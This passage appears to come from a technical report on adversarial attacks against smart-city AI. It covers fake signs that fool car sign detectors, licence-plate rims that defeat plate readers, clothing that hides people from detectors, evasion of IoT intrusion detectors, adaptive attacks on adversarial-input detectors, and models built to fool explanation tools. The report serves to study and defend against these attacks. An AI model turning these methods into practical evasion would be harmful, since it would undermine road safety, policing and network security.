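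The low test speed probably also helped the cars. For safety, the researchers drove at 5 mph, so a car took about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres. At 30 mph it would take less than four seconds and have fewer chances to detect the sign.

### Fake signs that look like logos

Wang and colleagues did not test fake signs on the four cars. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which shares two researchers with the earlier study, describes such an attack, called DiffSign. DiffSign uses an image generator to make a picture that resembles a logo or graffiti but that a sign detector detects as, for example, a stop sign. The search focuses on the object rather than its surroundings, and discourages features a person would recognise, such as the word "STOP".

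DiffSign succeeded 97% of the time against the commercial systems of two leading car brands, with two types of sign. It averaged 83.3% across physical tests at different distances, angles and light levels. The 97% can't be compared directly with the 6.7% for hiding attacks, because the patterns and the attacker's goal differed. Still, the 97% is what one would expect from the memory formula. Ma and colleagues point out that an attacker could put such a picture on a billboard, a T-shirt or the back of a van without touching a real sign. A false 5 km/h limit on a motorway could make an automated car brake hard in front of other traffic.

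### One perturbation for a whole driving video

Some researchers want a single image change that fools the network on every frame, whether or not a sign is in view. In *UniAda*, Zhang, Keung and colleagues (2024) tested this on three networks that turn camera images directly into steering and speed. They added faint digital noise to 14 recorded videos of 15 to 66 frames, half from a driving simulator and half from real streets. They did not test the attack on the road or in a live simulator.

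The attack is white-box. It searches for one perturbation that increases the combined error over all frames, giving more weight to whichever of steering and speed has changed less so far. On the simulated videos, with a budget of two brightness steps out of 255, the attack shifted steering by an average of 29° in one network and 26° in another, and speed by about 20 km/h in both. On the real videos, with a budget of five steps, it shifted the third network's steering by 3.5° and its speed by 11 km/h.

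Real footage may be harder to attack, but the third network also differs from the other two in using data about motion between frames, which the researchers did not alter.

Zhang and colleagues designed each perturbation on the same frames they used to test it. A real attacker would need to know the view from the car in advance and have access to the data between the camera and the network. The frames were also recorded, so they didn't change when the network steered wrongly, and the test cannot show whether a car would have left its lane or corrected itself.

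### A frame around a licence plate

In *Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates*, Kalidasu and Ganapathy (2026) attacked fast-alpr, an open-source plate reader that uses one network to find the plate and another to read its characters. They mounted a printed poster behind the plate so that a patterned border showed on all sides and every character stayed visible.

They designed the border using full knowledge of the reader and 240 photographs of their own car. The search rewarded patterns that made the first network less confident, made it include the border in the area it passed to the second network, and pushed the second network towards a false number. A further term favoured similar colours in neighbouring pixels, which makes a pattern easier to print. The resulting border contained large shapes resembling letters. In digital tests, leaving out the colour term nearly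 doubled the number of correct readings.

In outdoor tests at distances of up to 50 feet, one poster reduced correct readings by 49% across all conditions and by 60% in full sunlight. Adding the same pattern digitally to photographs reduced correct readings by 72.5%. In 14% of images, a second poster made the reader return a number the attacker had chosen, though that number differed from the real one by only two characters.

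At night with a camera flash, the first poster increased correct readings by 35%. The reflective plate shone brightly while the paper border stayed dark, so the characters were easy to read once the plate reader had found the plate. Kalidasu and Ganapathy think the border helped the reader find it, because they had designed the pattern to attract the first network's attention. A reflective poster might prevent this, but they did not try one, and they did not test infrared cameras.

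The result applies to one car, one plate and one reader. Kalidasu and Ganapathy chose not to test commercial readers, to avoid helping people misuse the method. The attack cost less than $100, and commercial AI coding assistants wrote all the software. The researchers argue that the border is legal in Texas because it covers no part of the plate, but this is their reading of the statute and court decisions.

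### Clothes that hide a person from a detector

Attackers usually hide a person by designing a pattern that lowers a detector's score for "person" and repeating it across a piece of cloth. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) describes how they also bend the pattern at random while designing it, to imitate folds in the fabric. The study tested one set of clothes against several defences, both digitally and with real garments.

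An adversarial clothing pattern designed on single images may stop working as the wearer walks. Zhou, Chan and colleagues therefore optimised theirs over whole walking sequences (*Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion*, 2025). They printed shirts, trousers and hats and report that these reliably suppressed detection in indoor and outdoor recordings. Wang, Long and colleagues built a camouflage pattern from small tiles so that they could adjust each part separately and still keep it looking natural (*AdvTiles*, 2026). They made the clothing and tested it at various distances and angles and against different backgrounds.

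These recordings are weak evidence that the clothing would fool a city's installed cameras. Most of the sign attacks that worked on academic models failed on commercial cars, and clothing designed to fool one detector may also fail against another. If a surveillance system needs only one clear detection to record someone, the clothing has to work for as long as that person is in view, just as an attack that hides a stop sign has to keep it hidden during a car's whole approach.

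### What a passer-by would notice

Most of these physical changes are easy to see, so the attacker relies on people finding them plausible. Eykholt and colleagues shaped their stickers like graffiti because people are used to seeing vandalised signs, but they did not test how passers-by reacted. Someone might still report the sign as damaged, and a repair crew would then remove the stickers without knowing they were an attack.

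Kalidasu and Ganapathy say the licence-plate border looks very unnatural to the human eye, though a driver behind the car might take it for decoration. Camouflage clothing is easier to overlook because many people wear it.

Fake signs have the opposite problem, because people may recognise them as signs. In Ma and colleagues' user study, 68% of participants identified pictures from an earlier method as real traffic signs. Such a picture is a sign in the wrong place, and a car that obeys it makes the same judgement a person would. Participants considered DiffSign's pictures more natural, as things they might see in daily life.

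An attacker who can reach the camera doesn't have to alter anything in the street. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes a dotted sticker that goes on the camera. The sticker's designers call it inconspicuous to someone viewing the camera's pictures. Passers-by would see only normal signs and vehicles unless they were there when the attacker applied the sticker.

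## Network intrusion detectors for IoT devices

Street cameras, parking sensors, smart meters and lamp controllers are small networked computers, and an intruder can attack them from another country. *Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation* (Debicha, Kenaza and colleagues, 2026) lists weak authentication, insecure storage and insecure communication protocols among the common faults of such devices. Many also have too little memory or processing power to run their own security software. A hijacked device can become part of a botnet, a group of infected machines under one attacker's control. The data set *detection_of_IoT_botnet_attacks_N_BaIoT* (2018) contains traffic from nine commercial devices infected with two real botnet programs, Mirai and BASHLITE.

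Since the devices can't protect themselves, operators monitor the network with an intrusion detection system. Older systems compare traffic with a list of known attack patterns, so they miss any attack that isn't on it. A classifier trained on examples of normal and malicious traffic may recognise an attack that wasn't in its training data.

IoT devices produce far too much traffic for people to check. *UNSW IoT traffic data with packets, flows, and protocols* covers 27 devices over about 203 days and contains 95.5 million packets, the small units in which networks send data. That is about 470,000 packets a day, from fewer devices than a single large road junction might have.

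### What the detector receives

Most detectors of this kind use numerical summaries of traffic rather than the content of messages. A program called a flow exporter groups packets into **flows**, each an exchange between two machines, and turns each flow into one row of numbers. The 27 devices produced 4.9 million flows, or about 24,000 a day.

A typical row gives the flow's duration, the number of packets and bytes sent in each direction, the protocol, and the port numbers, which identify the programs at either end. The University of New Brunswick's *iot diad 2024* data set has these features and a second set calculated over time windows, such as the number of packets from one address and the mean and variance of their sizes or timing. An attacker who changes one packet changes every window that contains it.

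The attacker wants the detector to label a malicious flow as normal. This is harder to plan than an attack on a public image service, because every test query is suspicious traffic. *A Holistic Review of Machine Learning Adversarial Attacks in IoT Networks* describes an attacker who can make only a few queries before the system raises an alarm. Attackers usually get around this limit by testing against a surrogate model instead.

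### An impossible flow

The fast gradient sign method moves every input value up or down independently. This suits images, since any combination of pixel brightness values is a valid picture. The table shows the same idea applied to an invented flow, with each value changed by at most 10%.

| Feature | Real flow | Altered flow | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 2.0 s | 2.2 s | Nothing |
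| Packets sent | 10 | 9 | Nothing |
| Packets received | 8 | 8.8 | Packets come in whole numbers, and the other machine sends these |
| Total packets | 18 | 19.8 | Sent plus received is 17.8 |
| Packets per second | 9 | 9.9 | 19.8 packets in 2.2 s is 9.0 per second |
| Protocol is TCP (1 = yes, 0 = no) | 1 | 0.9 | No flow is nine-tenths TCP |

A classifier will still label this row, because it only does arithmetic on the numbers it receives, so in a laboratory the row can count as a successful attack. On a real network, the attacker sends packets and the exporter calculates the row from them, so the row could appear only if the attacker had already broken into the monitoring system.

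Changes to real traffic also have side effects. If the attacker stretches the original flow to 2.5 seconds, the total rate falls from 9 to 7.2 packets per second, the sending rate from 5 to 4 and the receiving rate from 4 to 3.2. The attacker can't choose these rates separately, and one of them may make the flow look more suspicious.

The altered traffic must also still carry out the attack. Suppose a flood sends 1,000 packets in one second to overwhelm a server. Spreading them over two seconds halves the rate, and at a low enough rate the server can handle them. An attacker who alters an image doesn't face this constraint, because the image only has to look the same.

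Research has often ignored these limits. Harbi, Medani and colleagues (2024), in *Roadmap of Adversarial Machine Learning in Internet of Things-Enabled Security Systems*, reviewed 16 studies and found that methods based on the sign of the gradient were the most common form of attack. Ennaji, El Hajla and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially robust federated deep learning models for intrusion detection in IoT*, trained their detector with a perturbation budget of 0.3, citing Mądry and colleagues' work on images, and explained that this budget makes the attack strong without making the input unrecognisable. That reason makes sense for a picture of a digit, but a row of traffic statistics doesn't need to be recognisable to a person. Ennaji and colleagues also rescaled every feature by its typical variation, so the same 0.3 could mean a few milliseconds in one column and thousands of bytes in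 another.

### Four detectors and a constrained attack

In a study that appeared in March 2026, Debicha and colleagues aimed to respect the limits on what an attacker can change. They divide 13 common features into three groups. The attacker can directly change three of them: the flow's duration and the numbers of packets and bytes sent. Five others, such as totals and rates, depend on these three. The attack does not change the remaining five, which include the protocol, the ports and everything the other machine sends back. This division is a simplification, because an extra packet may well prompt an extra reply.

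They used two public collections, Bot-IoT and ToN-IoT, both recorded on test networks at UNSW Canberra. UNSW labelled the malicious records in ToN-IoT by the addresses of the machines that launched the attacks, which gives cleaner labels than a city could get from real intruders. Debicha and colleagues split each collection in half, giving one half to the defender and the other to the attacker. Each side trained four kinds of classifier:

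- **k-nearest neighbours** gives a flow the label of the most similar flows in its training data.
- **A decision tree** asks a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the flow lasted longer than 1.5 seconds.
- **A random forest** takes a vote among many decision trees.
- **XGBoost** builds its trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it.

Before the attack, all of them scored above 90% on the standard measures. None gives the attacker a useful gradient, as a neural network would, so the attack instead shifts a malicious flow by small amounts towards the average normal flow. It corrects any value that breaks the rules and stops when the surrogate labels the flow normal. The attacker then relies on the altered flow also fooling the defender's detector.

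XGBoost's detection of distributed denial-of-service attacks, floods of traffic sent from many machines at once, fell from 100% to 14% on Bot-IoT and from 96% to 38% on ToN-IoT. Detection of backdoors, which give an intruder a hidden way back into a system, fell from over 90% to below 10% for every classifier. On average across the four surrogates, the defender's detectors still caught between 49% and 64% of the altered flows.

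Two aspects of the experiment probably made the attack look stronger than it would be against a real city. The attacker's half of the data came from the same test network as the defender's, with the same devices and kinds of attack. An outsider who copied a city's network from public information would match it much less closely. The attacker also used the same 13 features as the defender, and Debicha and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not suit detectors that use other features.

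Debicha and colleagues also changed values in recorded flows. They argue that the constraints preserve what each attack does, but they did not send the altered traffic across a network to see whether it still caused harm. This matters a good deal for floods, whose average change in duration on ToN-IoT was between 0.32 and 1.05 seconds. They call this change subtle, but its effect depends on how long the flood lasts. Adding 1.05 seconds to a one-second flood roughly halves its rate, while adding it to a ten-minute flood makes no practical difference.

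### A filter in front of the detector

Debicha and colleagues' defence leaves the detector unchanged and puts a filter in front of it. The filter contains 13 small classifiers, each trained to recognise altered flows from a single feature. Those that did better on separate evaluation data get a larger weight *w*. One version of the filter combines their estimates *p* of the probability that a flow is altered into a weighted average:

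$$P(\text{altered}) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,p_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

If three classifiers have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and give probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the weighted sum is 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.02 = 0.65. The other version uses Dempster–Shafer combination, which merges uncertain evidence from several sources. The table lists average detection rates for altered traffic.

| Defender's classifier | No filter | Weighted average | Dempster–Shafer |
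|---|---|---|---|
| k-nearest neighbours | 49% | 68% | 68% |
| Random forest | 53% | 67% | 70% |
| Decision tree | 52% | 60% | 63% |
| XGBoost | 64% | 70% | 74% |

The paper describes the improvement as more than 20%, but the averages rise by only 6 to 19 percentage points. In one of the 16 pairings of surrogate and target, the weighted average lowered the decision tree's detection rate from 50% to 39%. A simpler defence, a single classifier trained to spot altered flows, did nearly as well for every detector except the decision tree.

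The design may explain part of the modest gain. Each small classifier receives the value of one feature, so none can detect that two values are inconsistent with each other. Five of the 13 use features the attack never changes. Their input is the same for an altered flow as for the original malicious flow, so they can help only by recognising malicious traffic in general.

Debicha and colleagues trained and tested the filter on separate sets of flows altered by their own method. They report no test against an adaptive attack, in which the attacker would include the filter in the surrogate and adjust the flow until both accepted it. Jin (2025) warns in *Safeguarding IoT Ecosystems from Adversarial Example Attacks* that defences for connected devices may fail against such attacks.

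The results for the defence are also only detection rates, which don't measure how much normal traffic the filter would stop by mistake. On the 27-device network described earlier, a false alarm rate of 1% would produce about 240 a day. The filter and detector together take about 2.3 times as long as a single classifier, which Debicha and colleagues consider acceptable for real-time use.

### The 99% result after retraining

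*Adversarial Training For Deep Learning-Based Cyberattack Detection In Iot-Based Smart City Applications* (Rashid, Kamruzzaman and colleagues, 2022) reports that adversarial inputs reduced detection accuracy by more than 70%. It also reports that a detector retrained on such inputs was over 99% accurate against all types of attack, including adversarial ones.

Harbi and colleagues report that the attacks were white-box and used five methods: the fast gradient sign method, a multi-step version of it, and three others that look for a small change or for the few features that matter most. Ennaji and colleagues add that the data came from the DS2OS dataset and that the retraining used samples from only one of the five, the Carlini–Wagner attack. If the 99% figure holds for the other four, the detector coped with methods missing from its training. That is a useful result, but the five methods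 are closely related and were already well known.

In describing the study, neither Harbi and colleagues nor Ennaji and colleagues mention an adaptive attack on the retrained model. Without one, the 99% figure shows only that the detector had learned to handle a known set of altered records. In traffic forecasting, Zhang found that training on one kind of attack could be almost useless against another.

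It is also doubtful that the inputs were valid traffic. All five methods were developed mainly for images, and without added constraints they can produce rows like the impossible flow above. Neither account describes any constraints. A detector trained on impossible rows may learn to recognise the impossibility itself, such as a total that doesn't match its parts. It would then score very well in laboratory tests but be no more robust against an attacker who sends real packets.

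Harbi and colleagues criticise the study by Rashid and colleagues for reporting only accuracy, the share of all records that the detector labels correctly. If 10 of 1,000 flows are malicious, a detector that misses seven of them and raises no false alarms is 99.3% accurate, but its detection rate is 30%. The 99% from Rashid and colleagues therefore can't be compared directly with the 60–74% that Debicha and colleagues report for their defended detectors. The lower figures are the better guide to what an operator might face, because the attacker in that study had to obey at least some of the rules of network traffic.

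### What "imperceptible" can mean in traffic records

People don't inspect flow records before the detector processes them, so a change to one can't be "imperceptible" in the way a change to a photograph can. Papers on intrusion detection often still use the word, usually to mean that the change is numerically small. As with road-sensor readings, the size of a change doesn't determine how easy it is to catch.

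A better test is plausibility, and *On and off the manifold* presents attacks designed to blend in with normal network behaviour. But what counts as normal depends on which devices are used for comparison. Suppose half the devices in a city send 4 packets per flow and the other half send 400. A flow of 202 packets, the average, would be close to the centre of the data although no device sends one. An attack that moves flows towards the average could produce such a flow. A detector trained on the whole city might accept it, whereas one trained on each type of device separately would have good reason to flag it. Lamp controllers and parking sensors do only a few things, which should make their normal traffic easier to learn than that of an office computer.

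People can also notice an attack by its effects. If a flood takes a city's parking website offline, staff will know within minutes, even if the detector labelled every flow as normal. A backdoor may sit unused for months without visible effects, and the detector may be the only way to find it. The fall in backdoor detection to below 10% is therefore more worrying than the fall for floods.

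## Finding the cause of a wrong output in a connected system

Suppose a city's speed forecast for a freeway route drops from 55 to 20 mph at 5.05 p.m., and navigation services start rerouting drivers. At 5.20 an operator checks a camera and sees no jam. Someone may have forged the sensor readings, but four ordinary causes could also have produced the same forecast. The operator has to identify the cause before deciding whether to call a repair crew, the software supplier or the police.

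| Cause | Example | Evidence for it | Why the evidence may be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real disturbance | A lorry stopped in a lane and drove off at 5.10 | Sensors further back slowed a few minutes later; video shows the lorry | The camera pointed elsewhere, or the system has overwritten the video |
| Faulty sensor | A loop kept reporting a vehicle after it had left | The next lane and the nearest sensors disagree with it | The fault comes and goes, and the loop passes its test the next morning |
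| Drift | A new bus lane has slowly changed how traffic moves | The route's errors have grown for weeks | The operator tracks only the average error for the whole network |
| Software change | An update altered how a gateway calculates speed | The errors began with the update, and the old version gives 55 mph | Nobody kept the old version or recorded the update |
| Attack | An intruder changed readings at the gateway | The sensor's own record differs from what the centre received | The sensor keeps no record, or the intruder deleted the gateway's |

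Drift is a gradual change in the data that makes a model less accurate without any attack. It rarely explains a sudden drop by itself, but it can leave a model so poorly matched to current traffic that an ordinary slowdown produces an extreme forecast.

### One speed with several causes

A single inductive loop does not measure speed. It reports a vehicle count and the occupancy, and software works out the speed. A vehicle of length *L* moving at speed *v* covers the loop for a time *L*/*v*. If *q* vehicles pass per hour, the share of time covered is *k* = *qL*/*v*, so

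$$v = \frac{qL}{k}$$

If 1,500 vehicles an hour pass over a loop detector and their average length, including the length of the loop itself, is 22 feet, the formula gives a speed of 55 mph at 11.4% occupancy. If the loop stays on too long after each vehicle, it might report 31% occupancy, and the calculated speed would fall to 20 mph. An attacker could send the same 31%, and a working loop could report it in slow traffic. The calculated speed would also be 20 mph if an update changed the assumed length from 22 feet to 8, even though the loop still reported 11.4%.

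*Measuring Traffic* (Bickel, Chen and colleagues, 2007) describes how California's freeway data system dealt with this problem. A single 30-second reading proved very hard to judge unless it was truly abnormal, but a full day of readings usually showed whether a loop was working. The system therefore checked each loop once a day. It measured how much the values varied and counted readings with zero occupancy, readings with occupancy but no vehicles, and readings above 35% occupancy, a limit the forged 31% would not exceed.

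The daily check also relied on the previous day's result, so a loop that failed or came under attack in the afternoon would still count as good that day. A loop with only a moderate number of bad readings would never fail the check. Bickel and colleagues show that comparing lanes can expose faults that are hard to find in one loop's data. *Optimal Detection of Faulty Traffic Sensors Used in Route Planning* (2017) applies the same idea to 40 sensors in Los Angeles, predicting each one's readings from its nearest neighbours. The faults in that test were simulated, and the threshold had to balance false alarms against missed faults.

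The pattern of failures can also help identify the cause. According to *Reconstructing the Traffic State by Fusion of Heterogeneous Data* (2009), when every detector on a stretch of road fails briefly at the same time, the cause is usually the communications system. When one or a few fail permanently, the cause is often poor installation. An intruder at a gateway could also affect a whole stretch at once, so simultaneous failures do not rule out an attack.

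### How often road sensors fail

Faulty sensors are common enough that an investigator should normally consider them first. The *District 04 Mobility Performance Report* (2025) from Caltrans, California's transport department, lists 52.7% of loop detectors in the San Francisco Bay Area as in good service in mid-2025 and the rest as nonoperational. The share in good service was 57% in the San Diego area, according to Caltrans' *District 11 Mobility Performance Report* (2025), and 80.2% in its *District 03 Mobility Performance Report* (2025).

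Traffic sensors have also failed at high rates in other places and years. *IncidentNet* (2024) cites a report that about 25% of New York's traffic sensors were not working when surveyed. In August 2019, 74% of California's freeway detectors were working and in good condition, according to Caltrans' *‘Signals, Signs and Sensors’ High on Fix-It List*. Caltrans (2014) attributed failures to age, construction work, copper wire theft and a shortage of maintenance staff.

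An attack could go unnoticed among this many ordinary failures. At the Bay Area rate, about 154 of 325 detectors would be out of service, while Zhang's attack on a single route altered five sensors and their immediate neighbours. However, these figures do not measure how many sensors send false readings, because "nonoperational" can include a loop that sends nothing, which is easy to recognise.

Failed sensors also make the remaining ones harder to check. If 52.7% of detectors work and failures are independent, the chance that both neighbours of a given detector work is 0.527 × 0.527, or about 28%. Failures tend to cluster, so the figure would be higher on some roads and lower on others.

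### Why the records may not settle it

The centre may not have the original readings. Suppose a gateway averages ten 30-second speed readings into one five-minute value and deletes the originals. Ten readings of 20 mph average 20 mph, and so do six readings of 0 and four of 50. The first set looks like slow traffic and the second like a faulty loop, but the archive contains the same number for both.

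The speed later used to check the forecast may come from the same sensors. If an attacker is still sending a false reading of 20 mph, the system will record 20 as the true speed and score the forecast as perfect. The operator needs an independent source, such as a camera or the speeds of passing vehicles, to discover the error.

Several organisations may hold parts of the evidence. A city might own the loops, a contractor maintain the gateways, a cloud company run the forecaster and a navigation firm display the result. Each could truthfully report that its part worked as designed. Their clocks may also differ. If the gateway's clock is five minutes slow, an investigator who matches records by time will compare each forecast with the wrong readings. *Downsides of Smartness Across Edge-Cloud Continuum in Modern Industry* (Chigullapally, Vittala and colleagues, 2026) lists unforeseen side effects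 between different connected systems among the hazards of such arrangements.

A device and a cloud server may also process the same data differently. The invented classifier from the start of the report labels a road congested when 3 − 0.1 × speed + 0.05 × occupancy is above zero. At 44.6 mph and 29.4% occupancy, the score is 0.01, so the classifier labels the road congested. If the roadside device first rounds these values to 45 and 29, the score is −0.05 and the label is free-flowing. An investigator who runs the unrounded values through the cloud version would not reproduce the device's output.

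### Why ordinary debugging struggles

A programmer usually finds a fault by repeating it and following the calculation step by step to the first wrong value. If a line divides by 100 where it should divide by 10, the programmer can correct that line and run the test again.

This method works for the gateway's speed formula but not for an adversarial input to a trained network. The network's code runs correctly, so every intermediate value is correct for the input it received. The fault lies in the learned weights as a whole, and changing one of them may spoil thousands of other forecasts. The network would still pass a test on normal data, as it did before the incident.

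False inputs may also pass validation checks, because a gradual fake slowdown in traffic looks like the start of rush hour and a hijacked device can sign forged readings.

### What an explanation tool can and cannot show

Explanation tools estimate how much each input contributed to an output. Suppose a simplified forecasting model adds 0.5 times the reading from sensor A, 0.3 times the reading from B and 0.2 times the reading from C. When all three readings fall from 55 to 20 mph, the forecast also falls from 55 to 20 mph. The tool would attribute 17.5 mph of the fall to A, 10.5 to B and 7 to C.

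That result is correct, and the investigator now knows which sensor to inspect first. But the three figures would be the same if the jam were real. The tool shows only how the readings led to the forecast, so the investigator still has to find out why the readings fell.

An attacker may also be able to manipulate the explanation. Suppose part of a forecaster uses the lower of the readings from sensors A and B. If A reports 20.0 mph and B reports 20.1, the output is 20.0, and a gradient-based tool attributes all of it to A. If the attacker raises A to 20.2, the output becomes 20.1 and the tool attributes it all to B. The output has changed by only 0.1 mph, but a technician would now check B instead of A, the sensor the attacker changed. Large networks contain many functions that switch between inputs or states in this way, including the one that replaces negative numbers with zero.

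Ghorbani, Abid and Zou demonstrated this kind of attack on image classifiers in 2017. Their small changes to the images left the label the same but greatly altered which pixels the tools marked as important.

A dishonest supplier could also mislead an investigator by building a model that defeats explanation tools. Some popular tools feed a model many artificial variations of an input and record its outputs. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built classifiers that detected these artificial inputs and treated them differently. The classifiers made biased decisions on real records, but the tools often attributed those decisions to a harmless feature. An investigator should therefore test an explanation by changing the supposed cause. If replacing A's reading with an estimate from its neighbours returns the forecast to 55 mph, A's reading affected the result, even if the tool attributed it to something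 else.

### Detectors and attackers who know about them

A reliable detector of adversarial inputs would shorten the investigation. Such detectors look for a statistic that differs between genuine and altered inputs. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner examined ten published methods, and *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks could evade all ten. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) explains that each method failed once the attacker optimised against the statistic it measured.

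In general form, the attacker adds the detector's suspicion score *D* to the original problem:

$$\max_{\delta}\; L\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big) - \lambda\,D(x+\delta)$$

The weight λ sets how strongly the search avoids suspicion. The attacker raises it until the altered input falls below the detector's threshold.

Suppose a detector in a traffic network flags any speed reading more than 15 mph below the average of its two neighbours. If every sensor reads 55 mph and an attacker lowers one to 20, the gap is 35 mph and the detector flags it. An attacker who knows the rule could instead alter the middle five of seven sensors in a row, so that the seven report 55, 42, 29, 20, 29, 42 and 55. The lowest reading is now only 9 mph below its neighbours' average, and no other gap is larger. The detector misses this attack, but the attacker has to alter five sensors instead of one.

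Later research found the same weakness in other defences. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* describes a review of nine defences accepted at a leading conference in 2018. Seven relied on making gradients hard to use, and the researchers bypassed all seven. *GraphRectify* (2026) warns that adaptive attacks can often bypass detectors that seem reliable against ordinary ones, so it uses attacks that target the classifier and the detector together.

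Some newer detectors have done better:

- *Learning to Verify* (2026) reports the strongest results among the detectors it compared when each faced an attack designed against it. In a matched comparison, however, a version without the "signatures" that give the method its name separated attacked images from clean ones better by one standard measure.
- *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) found that adaptive attacks easily bypassed a defence called SAC but left another, PAD, largely unaffected. The explanation offered is that the more robust defences look for properties a patch needs in order to work. An attacker who suppresses those properties also weakens the patch.
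- *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) presents a detector that watches for a series of similar queries. An adaptive attack succeeded only by adding a lot of noise, which the paper says defeats the purpose of an adversarial attack.

The last argument applies poorly to road sensors because no one watches most of their readings, so a large change can still help the attacker. An attacker with a surrogate model also doesn't send the target a series of queries, so defenders have no such series to detect.

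Detection may still be possible despite these results, and the second example suggests a promising approach. But an operator should not treat the absence of an alarm as evidence that no attack took place. VetTraffic, the traffic detector described earlier, lost much of its benefit when the attacker also tried to keep the suspicion scores low.

### A thousand alarms a day

Even against an attacker who does not adapt, a detector can produce too many alarms. A network of 325 sensors that reports every five minutes produces 325 × 288 = 93,600 readings a day. Suppose an attacker alters ten of them, and the detector catches 95% of altered readings and wrongly flags 1% of genuine ones:

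$$10 \times 0.95 = 9.5 \text{ true alarms} \qquad 93{,}590 \times 0.01 \approx 936 \text{ false alarms}$$

Only about one alarm in 100 is true. At two minutes per alarm, staff would need more than 31 hours to check one day's alarms. The table shows how the result changes with the false alarm rate when detection stays at 95%.

| False alarm rate | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are true |
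|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,680 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 936 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 94 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 9 | 50% |

The first row uses the rate at which *Learning to Verify* set its detector's threshold. That detector works on images, so the row only illustrates what that rate would mean for a sensor network.

An operator could require three alarms in a row from one sensor before acting. This rule would remove random errors, but it would still flag broken loops and real incidents along with possible attacks, because false alarms are not independent. A broken loop can send strange readings all afternoon, and a crash can slow traffic for an hour. If false alarms were independent, three in a row would occur by chance about once every 11 days, and the rule would still catch an attack from its first three readings 86% of the time.

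Bickel and colleagues report that attempts to detect traffic accidents from loop-detector data failed because of high false alarm rates. Attacks are probably much rarer than accidents, which makes detecting them harder.

### Noise or attack on a shared model

Telling an attack from ordinary disturbance is especially hard when a device and a server each run part of a neural network. A small camera may lack the computing power to run a whole image classifier, so it runs the first layers and sends their output, called intermediate features, to a nearby server. The server runs the remaining layers and returns a label. Because the server never receives the image, an investigator with only the server's records cannot see it.

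Yousefi and Debroy (2026), in *Noise-Aware Misclassification Attack Detection in Collaborative DNN Inference*, study an attacker who changes these features on their way to the server. The attacker first collects many of them and trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input to a short code and then rebuilds it. To alter a message, the attacker mixes its code *z*ₒ with a target code *z*ₜ and rebuilds the features from the mixture:

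$$z_\nu = (1-\nu)\,z_o + \nu\,z_t$$

A larger ν makes the attack stronger, but the attack often succeeded even at ν = 0, where the attacker mixes in nothing and only compresses and rebuilds the features. In one AlexNet test, it succeeded 83% of the time at this setting. A badly chosen compression program on the same link might therefore do similar damage without any attacker, and the investigator would have to tell the two apart.

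The defender trains a second autoencoder on normal features. It should rebuild normal features well and altered ones badly, so a large rebuilding error is a sign of attack. The detector also measures how far the code has moved from its usual range. One version wrongly flagged 0.4% of normal features on a clean connection and 30.1% when the researchers added bursts of noise like those on a poor radio link.

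The classifier itself was much less affected, losing only 0.57 percentage points of accuracy under noise that the researchers call severe. An operator could therefore get constant alarms from the detector while the camera system works normally.

The share of correct alarms also depends on how common attacks are. In that test, 99.6% of alarms were correct, but the reported figures imply that roughly half the samples were attacks. If only ten of 93,600 items were altered, the same error rates would mean that only about 2.5% of alarms were correct.

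Yousefi and Debroy reduce the noise problem by using a statistic that a few extreme values can't distort. Suppose the rebuilding errors for five features are 1, 1, 2, 2 and 50. The mean is 11.2, mostly because of the 50. The median is 2. The errors differ from it by 1, 1, 0, 0 and 48, and the median of these differences, called the median absolute deviation, is 1. It would still be 1 if the largest error were 5,000. A burst of noise affects only a few features and barely changes the median absolute deviation, so the detector can use this statistic to recognise noise.

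The table shows results for the VGG19 network, split at the deepest point tested, at five attack strengths. Each figure is the probability that the detector ranks a random altered sample as more suspicious than a random normal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Noise | Without the noise statistics | With the noise statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0.35–0.73 | 0.82–0.86 |
| Severe | 0.31–0.65 | 0.56–0.85 |
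| Extreme | 0.43–0.64 | 0.47–0.69 |

The new statistics helped at every noise level, but under extreme noise the detector was often close to guessing. Results varied with the network and where it was split. For MobileNet, one split still gave 0.94 under extreme noise.

The tests used 32-by-32-pixel photographs and simulated noise, and the defender knew what kind of noise to expect. The attacker had no access to the detector and could not query it, so the tests did not measure its performance against an adaptive attack. Recording the connection quality alongside each message would help investigators interpret alarms, because an alarm during a burst of radio interference is weaker evidence of an attack than the same alarm on a clear link.

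### When the target is further down the chain

An attacker may alter the input to one model to influence a later one. Choi, Alfeld and Ma (2026), in *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems*, represent a cyber-physical system as a set of states with possible moves between them. Their example is a self-driving car whose states include lane keeping, decelerating, passing, parking and stopped. The car uses different models and sensors in different states. The attacker wants it to stop as soon as possible.

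In each state *s*, the attacker chooses an action *a* and succeeds in forcing it with probability α. If the attempt fails, the car behaves as usual. The chance of moving to state *s*′ is then

$$\alpha_{s,a}\,\mathbf{1}[a \text{ leads to } s'] + (1-\alpha_{s,a})\,P(s' \mid s)$$

where the bracketed term is 1 if the chosen action leads to *s*′ and 0 otherwise, and *P* describes the car's normal behaviour. A standard planning method then finds the best action for every state, with a higher reward for reaching the target sooner.

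The best first move depends on components the car is not yet using. Suppose an attacker can push the car from lane keeping into either decelerating or parking, with a 50% chance of success each way. From decelerating, the attacker can force a stop 80% of the time, and from parking 20%. Ignoring the car's normal moves, the two routes succeed 40% and 10% of the time, so the attacker should make the car decelerate. If the manufacturer improves the sensors used while decelerating and cuts the 80% to 10%, that route succeeds only 5% of the time. The attacker should now aim for parking, although nothing has changed in the lane-keeping models. (One sentence in the paper states this preference the other way round, which conflicts with its own formula and appears to be a slip.)

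The car's settings also matter. If the car tends to slow down for hazards, a small false obstacle may be enough. If it tends to drive around them, Choi and colleagues suggest that the attacker would have to fake an obstruction across several lanes.

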